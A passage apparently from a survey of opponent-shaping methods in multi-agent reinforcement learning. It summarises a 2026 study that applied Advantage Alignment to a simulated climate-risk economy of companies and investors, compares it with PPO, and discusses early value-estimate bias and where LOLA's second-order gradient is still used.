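*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy under climate risk. Over 100 simulated years, companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change, and investors decide which companies to fund. The standard version has five companies and three investors. The researchers first made climate spending 70 times more effective than in the original simulator, because at the original setting even strong incentives to invest sustainably barely changed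 the outcome.

Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, with less climate spending and the same final climate risk. It kept working with up to ten agents. PPO agents that directly maximised everyone's combined reward failed to find the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors.

Some of this success may come from errors in the value estimates rather than from shaping. Duque and colleagues point out that early in training, value estimates lag behind the improving policy, so the agents' advantages are positive on average. The running total $S_t$ is then positive too, and the extra term rewards agent 1 for helping the others regardless of what they have done. This bias towards cooperation fades as the value estimates catch up, but by then it may have steered the agents away from mutual defection.

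ShapeLLM and both of these newer applications of Advantage Alignment don't use LOLA's second-order gradient. The gradient is still used in small games. For example, the LOLA agent in Lee and colleagues' November 2026 tournament used it, but only in repeated games with two moves.
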